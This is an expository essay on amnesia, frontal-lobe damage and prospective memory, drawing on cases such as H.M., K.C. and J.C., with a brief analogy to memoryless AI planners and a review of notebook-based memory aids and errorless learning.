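# Amnesic Patients, External Memory Aids and Environment-Driven Action

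## Amnesia, frontal lobe damage and the question about AI planners

Prospective memory is the ability to remember to carry out an intended action at a later time or when a certain event occurs. Someone who decides at breakfast to post a letter on the way home from work relies on it. Brain damage can impair this ability in more than one way.

J.C. was 20 when an artery burst in his brain and left him severely amnesic. He learned to make up for much of what he forgets with external memory aids, such as a notebook, a pager or a phone calendar. He forgets plans but can follow them once he reads them. *Coping with amnesia* (Wilson, J.C. and Hughes, 1997) gives the history of his system, based on ten years of notes by J.C., his aunt and his psychologist. *External cueing systems in the rehabilitation of executive impairments of action* (1998) describes R.P., a 50-year-old woman who had had a stroke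 seven years earlier. Her intellect and memory were intact, but she could remember a plan and still fail to act on it.

### Anterograde amnesia

J.C. has anterograde amnesia, a severe difficulty in forming new lasting memories after a brain injury. The best-known patient with it is H.M., a motor winder whose epilepsy no drug controlled. On 1 September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner parts of both of H.M.'s temporal lobes, up to 8 cm from the tips, including much of the hippocampus. The operation made the seizures less disabling but left H.M. unable to recognize the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom.

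Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, report the psychologist Brenda Milner's examination of H.M. in April 1955. He gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27, though he was 29. He had been talking to another doctor just before he came into the room but denied that anyone had spoken to him. His IQ was 112, slightly above the 104 he had scored before the operation, and a long series of tests showed no deficit in perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. But he scored 67 on a memory scale where the average, like that for IQ, is about 100. At home his mother had to tell him where the lawn mower was, even if he had used it the day before. Half an hour after eating lunch in front of Milner, he did not remember having eaten.

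H.M. and the two other badly affected patients in the series could remember a three-figure number or a pair of unrelated words for several minutes if nobody distracted them. They forgot it as soon as their attention moved to something else. This detail matters more than the others for understanding plans, because a person like H.M. can keep an intention only until something distracts him, and in ordinary life something always does. Another of the three, a doctor with an IQ of 122, had been in a hospital for six weeks when Milner visited. He explained that the place was naturally unfamiliar to him, since he had only arrived the night before. His inference was sound, but he had no memory of those six weeks.

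Three other conditions are easy to confuse with this one. Retrograde amnesia is the loss of memories from before the injury. The two often occur together. H.M., for example, did not remember that a favorite uncle had died three years before the operation, though his early memories seemed intact. Memories from the most recent years are usually affected most, according to *Amnesia* (1994), an encyclopedia essay that E.L. Glisky co-wrote. Short-term memory loss, as psychologists use the term, is nearly the reverse of what H.M. had. Short-term memory holds a handful of items for seconds, and amnesic patients perform normally on the standard test for it, repeating a string of digits. Dementia is a broader decline that affects reasoning, language or other abilities along with memory, and in Alzheimer's disease it gets worse over the years. A review by Spíndola and Brucki (2011), *Prospective memory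 in Alzheimer’s disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment*, found that people with Alzheimer's also do badly at carrying out delayed intentions. But these patients have so many other impairments that they are a poor guide to the effects of memory loss alone.

The brain regions involved in amnesia are fairly well established. Scoville and Milner studied nine patients with tissue removed from both sides of the brain. The eight whose surgery reached the hippocampus all had some memory loss, and the ninth, who lost only tissue in front of it, had an excellent memory. Scoville never removed the hippocampus alone, so these cases could not show how much the loss of neighboring tissue contributed. A later patient described in *Memory in Psychiatric Disorders*, R.B., helps answer this question because he had damage to a single cell field of the hippocampus and a milder form of the same deficit. Damage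 to the diencephalon, deeper in the brain, can produce a similar amnesia. The classic cause of that damage is the vitamin B1 deficiency that sometimes comes with long-term heavy drinking.

Surgery like H.M.'s is a rare cause of amnesia. Loss of oxygen to the brain is a more common one, and accounts for all five amnesic patients in *Short-term retention of relational memory in amnesia revisited*. Other causes include encephalitis, head injury, tumors and burst blood vessels. A doctoral student in *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* had to abandon his degree after three days of a flu-like illness, followed by seizures. Inflammation had damaged his hippocampus on both sides, but his executive functions were still within the normal range. Such cases are uncommon, which makes them useful to researchers. Most injuries cross anatomical boundaries,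 and many people with amnesia also have some frontal damage.

### Executive function and frontal damage

Executive function refers to the control processes that set goals, order steps, keep behavior on the goal and stop unsuitable actions. *Prospective Memory Impairment and Executive Dysfunction in Prefrontal Lobe Damaged Patients* (Carlesimo, di Paola and colleagues, 2014) lists planning, working memory (holding information in mind while using it), selective and divided attention, switching between tasks, and starting a task among these processes. All of them depend heavily on the frontal lobes. The outer upper part of the prefrontal cortex is especially important for planning and switching, and the inner surface for shutting out distraction.

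People with frontal lobe damage do not usually forget their day as H.M. did, though they may confuse the order of events or forget where they learned a fact. The damage can impair how they use what they remember, even when their scores on memory tests are normal. Some patients show goal neglect, failing to act on a goal they have understood and can still state. Others show utilization behavior, picking up and using objects in view without being asked or needing to.

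Carlesimo and colleagues examined a patient, V.B., with an unusually clear gap between knowing what to do and doing it. A severe head injury at the age of seven had damaged his right frontal lobe, but he later took a degree in philosophy. At 24 he went to a clinic because of seizures and mentioned that he had difficulty keeping appointments. He scored in the normal range on all the memory and executive tests. The examiner then gave him four small jobs to do in 15 minutes' time, such as switching on the light and signing the date on a piece of paper, and kept him busy with written exercises. There was a clock on the wall, but he had to turn his head to see it. In four rounds, V.B. remembered only once that he was supposed to do something, while healthy men of his age and education remembered 3.6 times on average. He could still recall most of the jobs themselves. Counting what he did after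 a prompt, he got 13.5 of the 16 jobs right, against 14.4 for the comparison group. A second patient, G.P., with damage to both frontal lobes, never started unprompted but carried out 15 of the 16 jobs once prompted.

Fish, Wilson and Manly (2010), in *The assessment and rehabilitation of prospective memory problems*, knew of no convincing case in which prospective memory alone had failed. Carlesimo and colleagues offer V.B. as one, but they also report that he could not hold back inappropriate responses and got stuck repeating himself, and his parents complained that he jumped to conclusions. Those sound like executive failures that the tests missed. The more cautious conclusion is that a person can pass the standard tests of memory and executive function and still fail to act at the right time.

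### Five steps from intention to action

Some intentions are tied to an event (give a colleague the message when she comes in) and others to a time. Gonen-Yaacovi and Burgess (2012), in *Prospective Memory*, explain that in both kinds the person is busy with something else during the delay, and the cue does not interrupt what they are doing. The main difference from an ordinary memory test, where the examiner asks the question, is that the person has to recognize the cue for themselves.

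Researchers divide the path from intention to action differently. Carlesimo and colleagues describe three phases. Jia, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Impairment in the Intention Formation and Execution Phases of Prospective Memory*, describe four, and *Neurocognitive Systems Related to Real-World Prospective Memory* treats the interval between noticing the cue and acting on it as a separate phase. Five steps are enough to include all these phases, and a person has to complete every step to take a tablet due at 6 p.m.

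1. Form the intention. At noon a doctor tells the patient to take one tablet at six, and the patient decides to do so. Someone with H.M.'s pattern of damage can manage this, since understanding and reasoning are intact. A frontal patient who plans badly may settle on something vaguer, like "this evening".
2. Keep it. Between noon and six there is lunch, a phone call and a walk. Amnesia wipes out the intention here, probably within minutes. V.B. would still have it at six.
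3. Retrieve it at the right moment. Nothing in the room changes at six o'clock. The thought of the tablet has to come up while the patient is watching television, and this is where V.B. failed. An amnesic patient has nothing left to retrieve. If the instruction is in a notebook, the patient still has to look in the notebook at about the right time.
4. Start the action. The patient now knows that the tablet is due and has to get out of the chair. Some people with frontal damage can say what they ought to be doing and stay where they are.
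5. Stay with it to the end. The patient has to reach the kitchen, find the bottle, take out one tablet and swallow it. A frontal patient may see bread on the counter and start making a sandwich. An amnesic patient may lose the errand halfway if the doorbell rings.

Fish and colleagues, following an earlier account by Ellis, point out that after the fifth step a person must also mark the intention as achieved, to avoid repeating the action. Repetition is a hazard for someone with amnesia, because a patient who has taken a tablet and forgotten doing so still has reason to take another.

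Fish and colleagues propose a rough rule for telling the failures apart. People with poor memory lose the content of the intention, while those with adequate memory usually fail because of attention, monitoring or some other limit on control. The rule has exceptions in both directions, because a distracted person may never store the intention properly, and someone with a weak memory has more need to keep checking the clock.

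The steps are more than a convenient description, because researchers can measure some of them separately. Jia and colleagues asked 31 people with Parkinson's disease and 27 healthy people to plan how they would tackle six short tasks, do other tests for a while, and then start on the plan by themselves after filling in their date of birth on a form. The patients made much less detailed plans, scoring 8.2 against 13.6. They remembered their plans about as well as the healthy people did, with 25 of the 31 patients and 24 of the 27 healthy people able to recall them. Only 11 patients and 14 healthy people started at the right moment, so nearly half of the healthy people missed the cue. The study was too small to rule out a real difference between the groups at that step.

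### Kinds of clinical evidence

H.M. and V.B. are single cases. One well-studied case is enough to disprove a claim that two abilities are always lost together, but it cannot show how often one is lost without the other. Clinicians also write up the patients they find remarkable, so the published cases are not a representative sample of people with brain injuries.

A single-case experimental design is different, despite the similar name. The researcher introduces and withdraws a treatment in one person and compares the phases. The common form, ABAB, alternates a phase without the aid (A) and a phase with it (B), twice. If the patient acts on time in both B phases and slips back in the A phase between them, natural recovery and luck are poor explanations. *External cueing systems in the rehabilitation of executive impairments of action* used this design with R.P. The result holds for the person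 tested but may not carry over to other patients. The method also works better for treatments that can be withdrawn, such as a pager, than for those that can't, such as teaching the patient a habit.

Group studies compare averages. Some, like that of Jia and colleagues, compare patients with healthy people, while trials compare patients who received one treatment with patients who received another, or none. Gopi, Wilding and Madan (2022), in *Memory rehabilitation*, describe an experiment by Berg and colleagues that shows why trials need both objective tests and comparison groups. Some memory-impaired patients learned memory strategies, while others only did drills and played memory games. Both groups reported that their memory had improved, but only the strategy group improved on objective tests. The drill group scored much like people who had received no training.

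Gopi and colleagues find that research on computer-based training has small samples, little or no follow-up and outcome measures remote from daily life. A trial's average result can also hide important differences between patients. J.C. and R.P. could both have joined a trial for "people with brain injury", although he needed something to store the plan and she needed something to prompt her to start it.

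### Memoryless planners

A memoryless planner is an AI component that produces plans from its current input and carries no internal state from one planning cycle to the next. At the start of each cycle it receives a statement of the goal, some record of what has happened so far, and whatever the wider system can observe of the world, such as the files in a folder. Other components, or people, carry out the plan and record the results. Whatever the planner acquired in training stays the same throughout, a little as H.M. kept his education and his powers of reasoning. If such a system works toward one goal for weeks, the planner has to find that goal each time in the records and the half-finished work. Can a system have a lasting purpose if the part that plans does not retain it? J.C.'s case suggests that it can, at least where someone keeps the records well. But neither R.P. nor V.B. had lost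 the plan, which is a reason to ask what else such a system needs.

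## What people with amnesia can still pursue without an aid

A person with severe amnesia can hold an intention for a short time without help. They also draw on preferences, old knowledge and habits in any plan. What a notebook has to contain depends on how well each of these survives.

### How long an intention lasts

Milner later described how H.M. kept the number 584 in mind for about a quarter of an hour while nobody distracted him. He continuously worked through a scheme in which the digits add up to 17, taking away 8 leaves 9, and 9 splits into 5 and 4. About a minute after his attention shifted, he had forgotten the number and did not know that anyone had given him one. Active rehearsal like this works for a number or a couple of words, but ten pairs of words are more than patients can keep repeating, so they may do badly almost immediately after hearing them.

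Daniel Schacter saw a similar limit in 1983, when he played golf with a man in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease. The man chose suitable clubs and used the game's jargon correctly. He could usually find his ball if he teed off second and walked straight to it, but if he teed off first and had to wait for Schacter's shot, he often had no idea where it had gone. He had known the aim of the game for years but lost track of where he was in it.

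Distraction may disrupt more than rehearsal. Even in amnesia, a lasting memory might begin to form before the next activity interferes with it. Cowan and colleagues tested this idea in 2004. Six patients with amnesia from various causes and six healthy people of similar age listened to lists of words. They then either took psychological tests or rested in a quiet, dark room, for ten minutes in some sessions and an hour in others. Both groups remembered more after resting, and the same was true of stories, according to *Should we all just take 10?*, a review of research on rest and memory (Parra, Zhang and Radvansky, 2026).

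Parra and colleagues doubt that much of the benefit of being left alone in the dark comes from patients repeating the words to themselves. Few people could recite a story for an hour, least of all people with amnesia, and rest also helps healthy people remember material that is nearly impossible to rehearse, such as routes.

Dewar and colleagues varied the timing of the distraction instead. Their patients had amnestic mild cognitive impairment, a memory problem less severe than H.M.'s. The patients were tested nine minutes after learning and spent part of that time naming pictures. They retained more when the naming began six minutes after learning than when it began immediately or after three minutes. The timing made no difference to healthy people. The patients' new memories seem to be most fragile in the first few minutes.

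It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. Alber and colleagues found that it remained after a week in people with memory deficits, but Evans and colleagues found that it had disappeared by then in stroke survivors. McGhee and colleagues found that patients also benefited from a rest before learning, which is hard to explain if rest works by protecting a memory that has just formed. McGhee's later, unpublished experiments did not replicate that result. Parra and colleagues pooled 142 effects from 51 studies and found larger benefits in patients than in healthy people.

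Spending the afternoon in a dark room to remember to take a tablet at six is impractical, so it is better to write the instruction down at once, before the next conversation.

### What K.C. kept

Much of the evidence on what survives without recollection comes from one man, Kent Cochrane, known in the research as K.C. He had a motorcycle accident in October 1981, when he was 30. *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory* (Gao, Keith and colleagues, 2020) describes the three decades of testing that followed and the examination of his brain after he died in 2014. His right hippocampus was 91% smaller in volume than that of healthy people his age, and his left was 83% smaller.

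K.C. had no episodic memory, meaning he could not recall a single event from his life, before or after the accident. He kept most of the factual knowledge, or semantic memory, that he had acquired before the accident, including that he had finished high school and that his brother had died. His IQ was average, and apart from poor verbal fluency he did well on tests of executive function. The accident injured his frontal lobes and other areas as well as his hippocampus, so his impairments may not all come from hippocampal damage. But an ability he kept probably does not depend on the tissue he lost.

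K.C. was a daredevil who worked as a roadie for rock bands before his accident, but he became calm and quiet afterwards. Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014) report in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* that when psychologists asked him to describe himself, he described his personality as it was after the accident. He must have learned this after the injury, although he could not remember any occasion when he learned it. Gao and colleagues note that he could pick up a few new facts about himself and the world, mostly through heavy repetition. *Memory as Social Glue*, a study of close relationships in amnesia, reports that he was friendly and cooperative but rarely started a conversation.

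Emotions can also outlast the memory of their cause. In 2010 Feinstein, Duff and Tranel showed sad and happy film clips to five patients with hippocampal damage. The patients soon forgot most of what they had seen, but the feelings remained. A lingering mood could affect what someone chooses to do next, but they cannot learn from it what happened or what they meant to do about it.

### Choosing between now and later

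A person who cares only about the present has little use for a long-term plan. One way to measure concern for the future is to offer a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. Most people discount delayed rewards, meaning they value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. If amnesia made people care only about the present, they should discount very steeply.

*Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel* (Kwan, Craver and colleagues, 2011) found that K.C., who had amnesia, discounted future rewards at a rate within the normal range. For her doctoral thesis, *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time* (2015), Kwan tested him again with five other amnesic patients and compared them with 20 healthy people. Participants chose between a smaller hypothetical reward now and a larger one ($100 or $2,000) after a delay of between one week and ten years.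 For each delay, a computer offered six choices, adjusting the immediate sum after each answer to find the amount that the person valued as much as the delayed reward.

Plotting these sums against the delay gives a curve, and the area under it measures how much a person values the future. An area of 1 means delay makes no difference, while an area near 0 means the person gives almost no weight to anything they have to wait for. All six patients scored within the normal range for both amounts. K.C. was at the middle of the healthy group for $100 and slightly above it for $2,000. The patients were also no more reckless than healthy people when choosing between a certain sum and a gamble.

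The patients gave little explanation for their choices. Four of the six, including K.C., told Kwan that they had relied on a gut feeling. K.C. could not imagine spending the money and said he supposed he would put it in the bank. Another patient, D.A., said he had estimated inflation and interest rates, drawing on his old profession. Gao and colleagues therefore allow that the patients may make normal choices through a different process.

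Like many people, K.C. chose inconsistently between gambles. He preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so a consistent chooser would pick the same amount both times. One theory is that people take the certain $3,000 because they expect to regret gambling and losing. K.C. may have been able to anticipate regret without picturing it, or regret may have nothing to do with the effect.

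Damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes may disturb these choices more than amnesia does. Sellitto, Ciaramelli and di Pellegrino found in 2010 that people with such damage discounted future rewards unusually steeply, but Fellows and Farah did not find this in 2005.

These tests leave out a large part of pursuing a goal. Both options are on the screen when the person chooses, and the person doesn't have to wait a year and remember the reason for waiting. The tests show that K.C. would give sensible weight to the future when asked, but not that he could act on that preference the next day.

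People with amnesia also have trouble learning from results. In the Iowa Gambling Test, players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay large sums but lose money overall, while the other two pay modest sums and make money overall. Healthy players gradually learn to prefer the modest decks. Patients with hippocampal damage developed no preference for any deck, even when they could draw the next card without a delay, according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain injury. K.C. also did poorly on this test, but he was neither impulsive nor drawn to risk in a card game that did not require memory of earlier draws. He seems to have had reasonable preferences but no good way to learn which options satisfied them.

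### The dispute over being "stuck in time"

In an interview published in 1985, the psychologist Endel Tulving asked K.C. what he would be doing the next day. K.C. did not know. He described his state of mind as "blank" and compared it to swimming in the middle of a lake with nothing to hold him up. Hassabis and colleagues found a related problem in 2007, when they asked patients with hippocampal damage to imagine scenes such as lying on a tropical beach. *From memory to prospection*, a review of research on remembering and imagining, reports that the patients' descriptions lacked spatial coherence and that some could imagine only the sky.

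Craver and colleagues disagree with researchers who conclude from such findings that people with this kind of amnesia live in a permanent present. K.C. could explain that the past is fixed and that he could change the future by acting differently. He put 10 of 15 events from his life in the right order on a timeline. Four of the five he misplaced were events he did not know about, including three accidents in which he had lost consciousness. However, he placed events too close to the present and thought he was about ten years younger than he was. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored high on concern for the future and in the lowest percentile on living for present pleasure.

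The opposing view, that the hippocampus is necessary for a sense of one's own past and future, rests partly on evidence from confabulation, in which patients sincerely report false memories or plans. These patients still have a personal past and future in mind. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* cites a review of 79 of them, none of whom had hippocampal lesions. K.C., who had almost no hippocampus, was not prone to confabulation.

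The disagreement is partly about words. Craver and colleagues accept that K.C. lacked "temporal consciousness" if that means only remembering one's own past and imagining one's own future. They object to using the term to include knowledge of time and concern for the future, which he had. They also suspect that the underlying problem is constructing a detailed scene. K.C. also had trouble retelling fairy tales and Bible stories in detail, which did not require him to imagine his own future.

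The evidence here favors Craver and colleagues, although K.C.'s calm may not be typical. Servais, Gérard and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients*, describe three people with severe amnesia after brain inflammation who repeatedly felt that they had only just become conscious. One compared it to waking from a three-minute nap. The musician Clive Wearing, who has one of the most severe amnesias on record, wrote over and over in his diary that he was now awake. Normal questionnaire scores do not rule out this kind of experience, which may make it harder for a person to feel that yesterday's plan is their own.

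Kwan found that patients with mild or moderate amnesia imagined future events in more detail when she gave them specific cues from their own lives instead of single words. In healthy people, thinking about an upcoming personal event makes a delayed reward more attractive. Kwan, Craver and colleagues examined whether this effect depends on the ability to imagine the event in detail in *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*. Most of the amnesic patients in Kwan's thesis showed the effect, although they imagined the events poorly. Palombo and colleagues did not find it in their patients, so the question remains open.

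### Skills and habits

Practice can change what an amnesic person does even when they do not remember practicing. Much of the evidence comes from Korsakoff's syndrome, the amnesia caused by vitamin B1 deficiency. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff’s Syndrome* (Oudman, Nijboer and colleagues, 2015) covers experiments in which patients learned to keep a stylus on a moving target as well as healthy people did. In another study, patients kept the skill after a week without practice. Amnesic patients who learned to read mirror-reversed words could still do it 13 weeks later, though they had trouble recognizing the words they had practiced.

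Over seven sessions, one man with Korsakoff's syndrome learned a method for squaring two-digit numbers. He applied it as quickly as healthy people but could not state the rule or handle exceptions to it. Each step of the method led him directly to the next. Skills that leave more choices open, such as finding a way through a maze, were harder for patients to learn. Oudman and colleagues caution that the studies are small and several lacked healthy comparison groups. Many people with Korsakoff's syndrome also have executive problems, so not every failure is due to memory.

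Training can extend this kind of learning to useful work. In the 1980s Elizabeth Glisky and Daniel Schacter taught amnesic patients, including K.C., computer terms with a method they called vanishing cues. The patient sees a definition with as many letters of the term as they need to guess it, and the trainer removes the letters over repeated trials. Glisky and Schacter later taught a woman with severe amnesia a data-entry job. She practiced its parts in the laboratory until she could do the work in the company's office.

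What patients learn this way tends to be rigid, and they may be unable to use it in a new situation. After five years of working in a library, K.C. could not recall its floor plan when psychologists asked him to. A practiced routine is therefore most reliable where the task and surroundings stay much the same.

### An intention given only once

Lloyd, Oudman and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic future thinking together with observational learning benefits prospective memory*, combined a practiced task with a new intention. Nine people with Korsakoff's syndrome practiced sorting pictures of household objects into rooms on a touchscreen until they got ten in a row right. They then read an instruction to press the space bar whenever a particular object appeared, such as an apple, instead of sorting it. After about five minutes of other tests, they returned to the sorting task, where the object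 appeared seven times among 45 pictures.

Each patient did this twice, once after closing their eyes and imagining themselves carrying out the extra instruction. Imagining it made no difference. Across all the sessions, only one patient followed the extra instruction correctly, and only for one picture. Yet the patients sorted 89% of the objects into the right rooms. They had practiced the sorting, and pictures of the rooms stayed in the corners of the screen. When the researchers asked about the extra instruction at the end, the patients recalled it only about one time in six.

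In a second experiment, with 26 patients, Lloyd and colleagues added a short video of someone carrying out the instruction. This time, imagining the action in advance helped, mainly among patients whose general cognitive abilities were better preserved. A comparison group of 12 people with alcohol problems but no Korsakoff's syndrome performed almost perfectly without imagining the action first.

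An amnesic person is also more likely to act on an intention when the current task directs their attention to the right cue. Altgassen and colleagues found that patients performed better when the important object had a red outline. Brunfaut and colleagues asked patients to press a key whenever a word named an animal. The patients almost always failed while counting the letters in each word but did fairly well while explaining what the words meant, perhaps because they were already thinking about the meaning.

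A person like K.C. could therefore supply much of a purpose himself. He could give a sensible answer about whether he wanted to stay healthy, and weigh a drawback today against a benefit next year. With enough practice, he might also learn a fixed routine for taking a tablet. But if a doctor gave him a new instruction only once, he would need an external record of what to do, when to do it, and whether he had already done it. The results from the card decks suggest that someone would also need to write down if a tablet made him ill, because otherwise he would have no reason to choose differently the next time.

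## Notebooks and diaries as a store of intentions

J.C. built the kind of record that someone like K.C. would need. When he entered rehabilitation, he reportedly could not remember anything from one minute to the next. Within ten years he had a sophisticated system of memory aids, which he kept refining.

### J.C.'s ten years of notes

J.C. was a 20-year-old university student when an aneurysm, a weak bulge in the wall of an artery, burst on the left side of his brain. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* (Dienes, Baddeley and Jansari, 2012) describes his condition at 42. A brain scan showed damage only in the area of the hippocampus. He remembered his childhood and early adult life normally. On a standard memory scale he scored 8 for immediate recall, which is normal, and 0 for recall after a delay.

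J.C. was still severely amnesic 22 years after the injury, so whatever he had gained in daily life came from the aids, his skill in using them and the people who helped him, rather than from a recovery of his memory.

Wilson and colleagues call their account of J.C.'s memory aids a natural history. His aunt and psychologist could note down things he had no way of knowing about, such as an appointment he missed and then forgot. But the researchers followed the system as it developed and did not test its parts separately, so their account can't show which aids helped him most or how he would have managed without his aunt.

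The ten years J.C. spent improving his system are as important as the result. To improve a system, a person has to notice where it fails, and someone with amnesia forgets the failures. Written notes and an attentive relative can provide a record of them. This may partly explain why J.C. could keep improving his system when other patients with amnesia could not learn from their losses in a card game.

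### How an intention passes through a notebook

The psychologists Sohlberg and Mateer designed a memory notebook that, according to Gopi and colleagues, has sections for orientation (facts such as the date and where the person is), daily activities, appointments, transportation, names and feelings.

Suppose a patient with this notebook gets a call from the dentist on Tuesday, offering an appointment at three on Thursday. The patient understands the offer and accepts it, but has to write it in the appointments section during the call, because a knock at the door afterwards could make them forget the whole conversation. The entry also has to make sense to someone who remembers nothing about the call, so "Dentist, Thursday 3 p.m., leave at 2:15" is better than "Thursday, 3", which would be useless. The bus number can go in the transportation section.

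On Thursday the patient has to open the notebook in time, find the right day and set off, and may need to look again on the bus to check where to get off. Afterwards the patient has to cross out the entry, or it will still be a reason to go. The notebook can store the intention between Tuesday and Thursday, but the patient has to do everything else. The phone call prompts the patient to write the entry, but nothing comparable on Thursday prompts the patient to read it.

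Small physical details can decide whether a memory aid works. Judd's practical guide, *Memory Compensations*, recommends that the aid fit in the person's pocket or bag, with a pen within reach, writing large enough to read and words the person understands. Its purpose should be obvious from looking at it, so that a patient who has forgotten the training might still work out what the notebook is for.

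Writing a usable entry takes language skills that amnesia sometimes affects. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia II*, a study of H.M.'s speech and writing, finds no evidence that he ever made or used diaries or similar reminders. The study suggests that he may have found such entries hard to write and to understand later. A simpler explanation may be that he lived with his mother, who told him where things were.

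### Teaching someone to use a notebook

Sohlberg and Mateer teach the notebook in three stages. In the acquisition stage, the patient learns what the sections are and what each is for. In the application stage, the patient practices making entries. In the adaptation stage, the patient uses the notebook in real settings. The order makes sense for someone with amnesia, who is likely to forget the lessons and has to rely on what they retain through repetition. A patient still unsure which section to use would find it hard to practice writing down an appointment at a noisy workplace.

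After six months of intensive training, a 19-year-old with severe memory problems used a notebook independently, needed little help with everyday tasks and got more done at work. His memory and ability to learn remained profoundly impaired.

The alternative is to train prospective memory directly. Fish and colleagues describe a patient with a brain injury who practiced simple delayed actions, such as raising a hand when a timer rang, for 58 hours over four and a half months. The patient initially failed after a delay of one minute, but by the end succeeded 40 to 80% of the time after eight minutes. That is a real gain, but not enough to keep an appointment several days away. The two patients had different injuries and took different tests, so the comparison is rough, but a notebook entry is still there to read after two days, just as it is after eight minutes.

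There is less controlled evidence for this kind of training than its wide use would suggest. One trial randomly assigned 45 people with moderate to severe traumatic brain injury to four groups of about 11. Everyone had eight individual sessions, but only two of the groups learned ways to compensate for prospective memory problems. An assessor who did not know which training each person had received then tested them. The groups that had learned to compensate improved more on a prospective memory test and increased their use of strategies more. However, the trial tested a package of strategies, and most people with a head injury have a different mix of problems from J.C.'s.

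Systematic reviews of memory rehabilitation after stroke, after traumatic brain injury and in multiple sclerosis concluded that the evidence was too weak to show whether it works. They found few randomized trials, many of which were of poor quality, and these measured success in different ways. Gopi and colleagues add that researchers know little about how much training a person needs to use an aid well in daily life. Six months was enough for one 19-year-old, but clinicians can infer very little from that case about how long someone else will need.

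### Why mistakes persist in amnesia

People usually learn from a mistake by remembering it. Someone who opened the wrong drawer for the scissors yesterday can recall doing so and try another one today. In *When implicit learning fails* (1994), Baddeley and Wilson proposed that eliminating errors is one of the main functions of explicit memory, which involves conscious recollection. Implicit memory affects behavior without recollection and does not separate right answers from wrong ones, so giving an answer makes the same answer more likely next time, whether or not it was correct.

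One experiment used the beginnings of words to test whether people learn better without making mistakes. In one condition, people guessed which word the experimenter had in mind, so they made mistakes before they learned the answer. In the other, the experimenter gave them the answer straight away. The experimenter then tested them nine times. Learning without errors helped young people, older people and people with amnesia. It helped the amnesic group most, and all 16 people in that group learned better this way.

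In 1998 Hunkin and colleagues offered a different explanation, arguing that preventing errors helps whatever explicit memory the patient has left. In their experiment, a person allowed to guess might see the letters AR, try ARCHES and then ARROWS, and finally hear that the word was ARTIST. They later tested implicit memory by asking people to complete a six-letter word that showed only a T in third place and an S in fifth. Errorless learning made no difference on this test, but it helped people recall the word from its first two letters, which Hunkin and colleagues treated as a test of explicit memory.

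Page, Wilson and colleagues, in *What is the locus of the errorless-learning advantage?*, point out a flaw in that test. The earlier mistakes could not interfere, because neither ARCHES nor ARROWS fits the pattern. They also object on logical grounds that if patients could remember well enough to tell the answer from their own guesses, the guesses would do no harm. Implicit memory, they argue, normally brings both to mind without letting patients tell them apart.

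They then ran their own experiments, the first with 23 people, nine of whom had severe memory impairments. Errorless learning helped both the severely and the moderately impaired. Participants were good at recognizing the learned words unless the wrong options included their own earlier guesses. The severely impaired group had almost no source memory, the ability to tell where a remembered item came from. These results support Baddeley and Wilson's account, at least for people with severe amnesia. The dispute makes little difference to a therapist, since both sides agree that it is better to prevent mistakes.

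Another small piece of evidence comes from J.C., whom Dienes and colleagues asked to predict whether a square would appear on the left or the right of a screen, 300 times a day on 18 days. The order was random, so there was nothing to learn, but people's guesses still drift toward what they have just seen. Compared with 50 healthy people, J.C. seemed to have an unusually high learning rate, meaning that the most recent squares affected his guesses strongly and earlier ones had less influence. If he learned practical tasks in the same way, a mistake he had just made would strongly influence what he did next, though one patient's results on a simple prediction task are weak evidence for this.

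Errorless learning also works for the skills that an aid requires. *Errorless learning in the rehabilitation of memory impaired people* (Wilson, Baddeley and colleagues, 1994) compared errorless with errorful learning in five single-case studies, using everyday material that included people's names and the steps for programming an electronic memory aid. Errorless learning worked better in every case.

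A therapist who follows this principle opens the notebook at the appointments section and has the patient write there, rather than asking the patient to guess where appointments go, because the patient might remember a wrong guess. Fish and colleagues describe a pilot study by Kixmiller in which five people with Alzheimer's disease learned to make a phone call to report some information. They watched the trainer make the call, then made it themselves with spoken prompts, and then alone with feedback. The training took six sessions over two weeks and also used recall after gradually longer gaps. Seven weeks later, they still did better on prospective memory tasks than untrained people.

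The method is slow because it teaches one item at a time over many repetitions, and Gopi and colleagues note that trainers rarely manage to prevent every mistake. It also creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to improve a system, as J.C. did. If the appointments move to another section, the patient's habit of turning to the old one becomes a mistake, and it may persist like any other.

### Who manages with aids

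J.C. and the 19-year-old are successes, but most people with brain injuries have no published case history. Wilson (1996) used long-term follow-up data to examine who still compensated for memory problems several years after rehabilitation. Age, the severity of the memory impairment and the presence of other cognitive deficits helped predict independence and the use of aids.

In *Who makes good use of memory-aids?*, Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2003) surveyed 100 people with brain injuries to test those findings. The most common aids were calendars, wall charts, notebooks and lists, and few people used electronic ones. Ten years later, *Technological memory aid use by people with acquired brain injury* surveyed 81 people who reported memory problems. Other research from that decade found that the people most likely to use technological aids had used technology before the injury and already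 relied on ordinary aids such as notebooks.

Familiarity would especially help someone with amnesia, because old knowledge tends to survive. A person who kept a diary for 20 years before the injury already knows what a diary is for and how to find a date in it, while someone who never kept one has to learn this with a damaged memory. But surveys like these can't show that familiarity is the cause. People who were well organized before an injury may do better afterwards for other reasons, and people who do well may find it easier to keep using their aids.

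J.C. fits part of this pattern. He was young, and his brain damage was confined to a small area. But his memory impairment was severe, so severity alone does not rule out success. He also evidently accepted that he needed help. Gopi and colleagues regard lack of awareness as a particular difficulty with external aids, because patients who do not believe they have a memory problem have little reason to carry a notebook.

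### V.J.A.

*Rehabilitation in severe memory deficit* (Sousa, 2017) describes a patient who had much less success, V.J.A., a 57-year-old farmer with six years of schooling. In 2014 he had several abdominal operations, was fed through a drip for 15 days and lost about 20 kg. On the third day after surgery he became agitated and began to hallucinate. The records do not mention any vitamin B1, and his later symptoms fitted Korsakoff's syndrome. He cried about his parents' deaths as if they had just happened, though they had died years before his illness.

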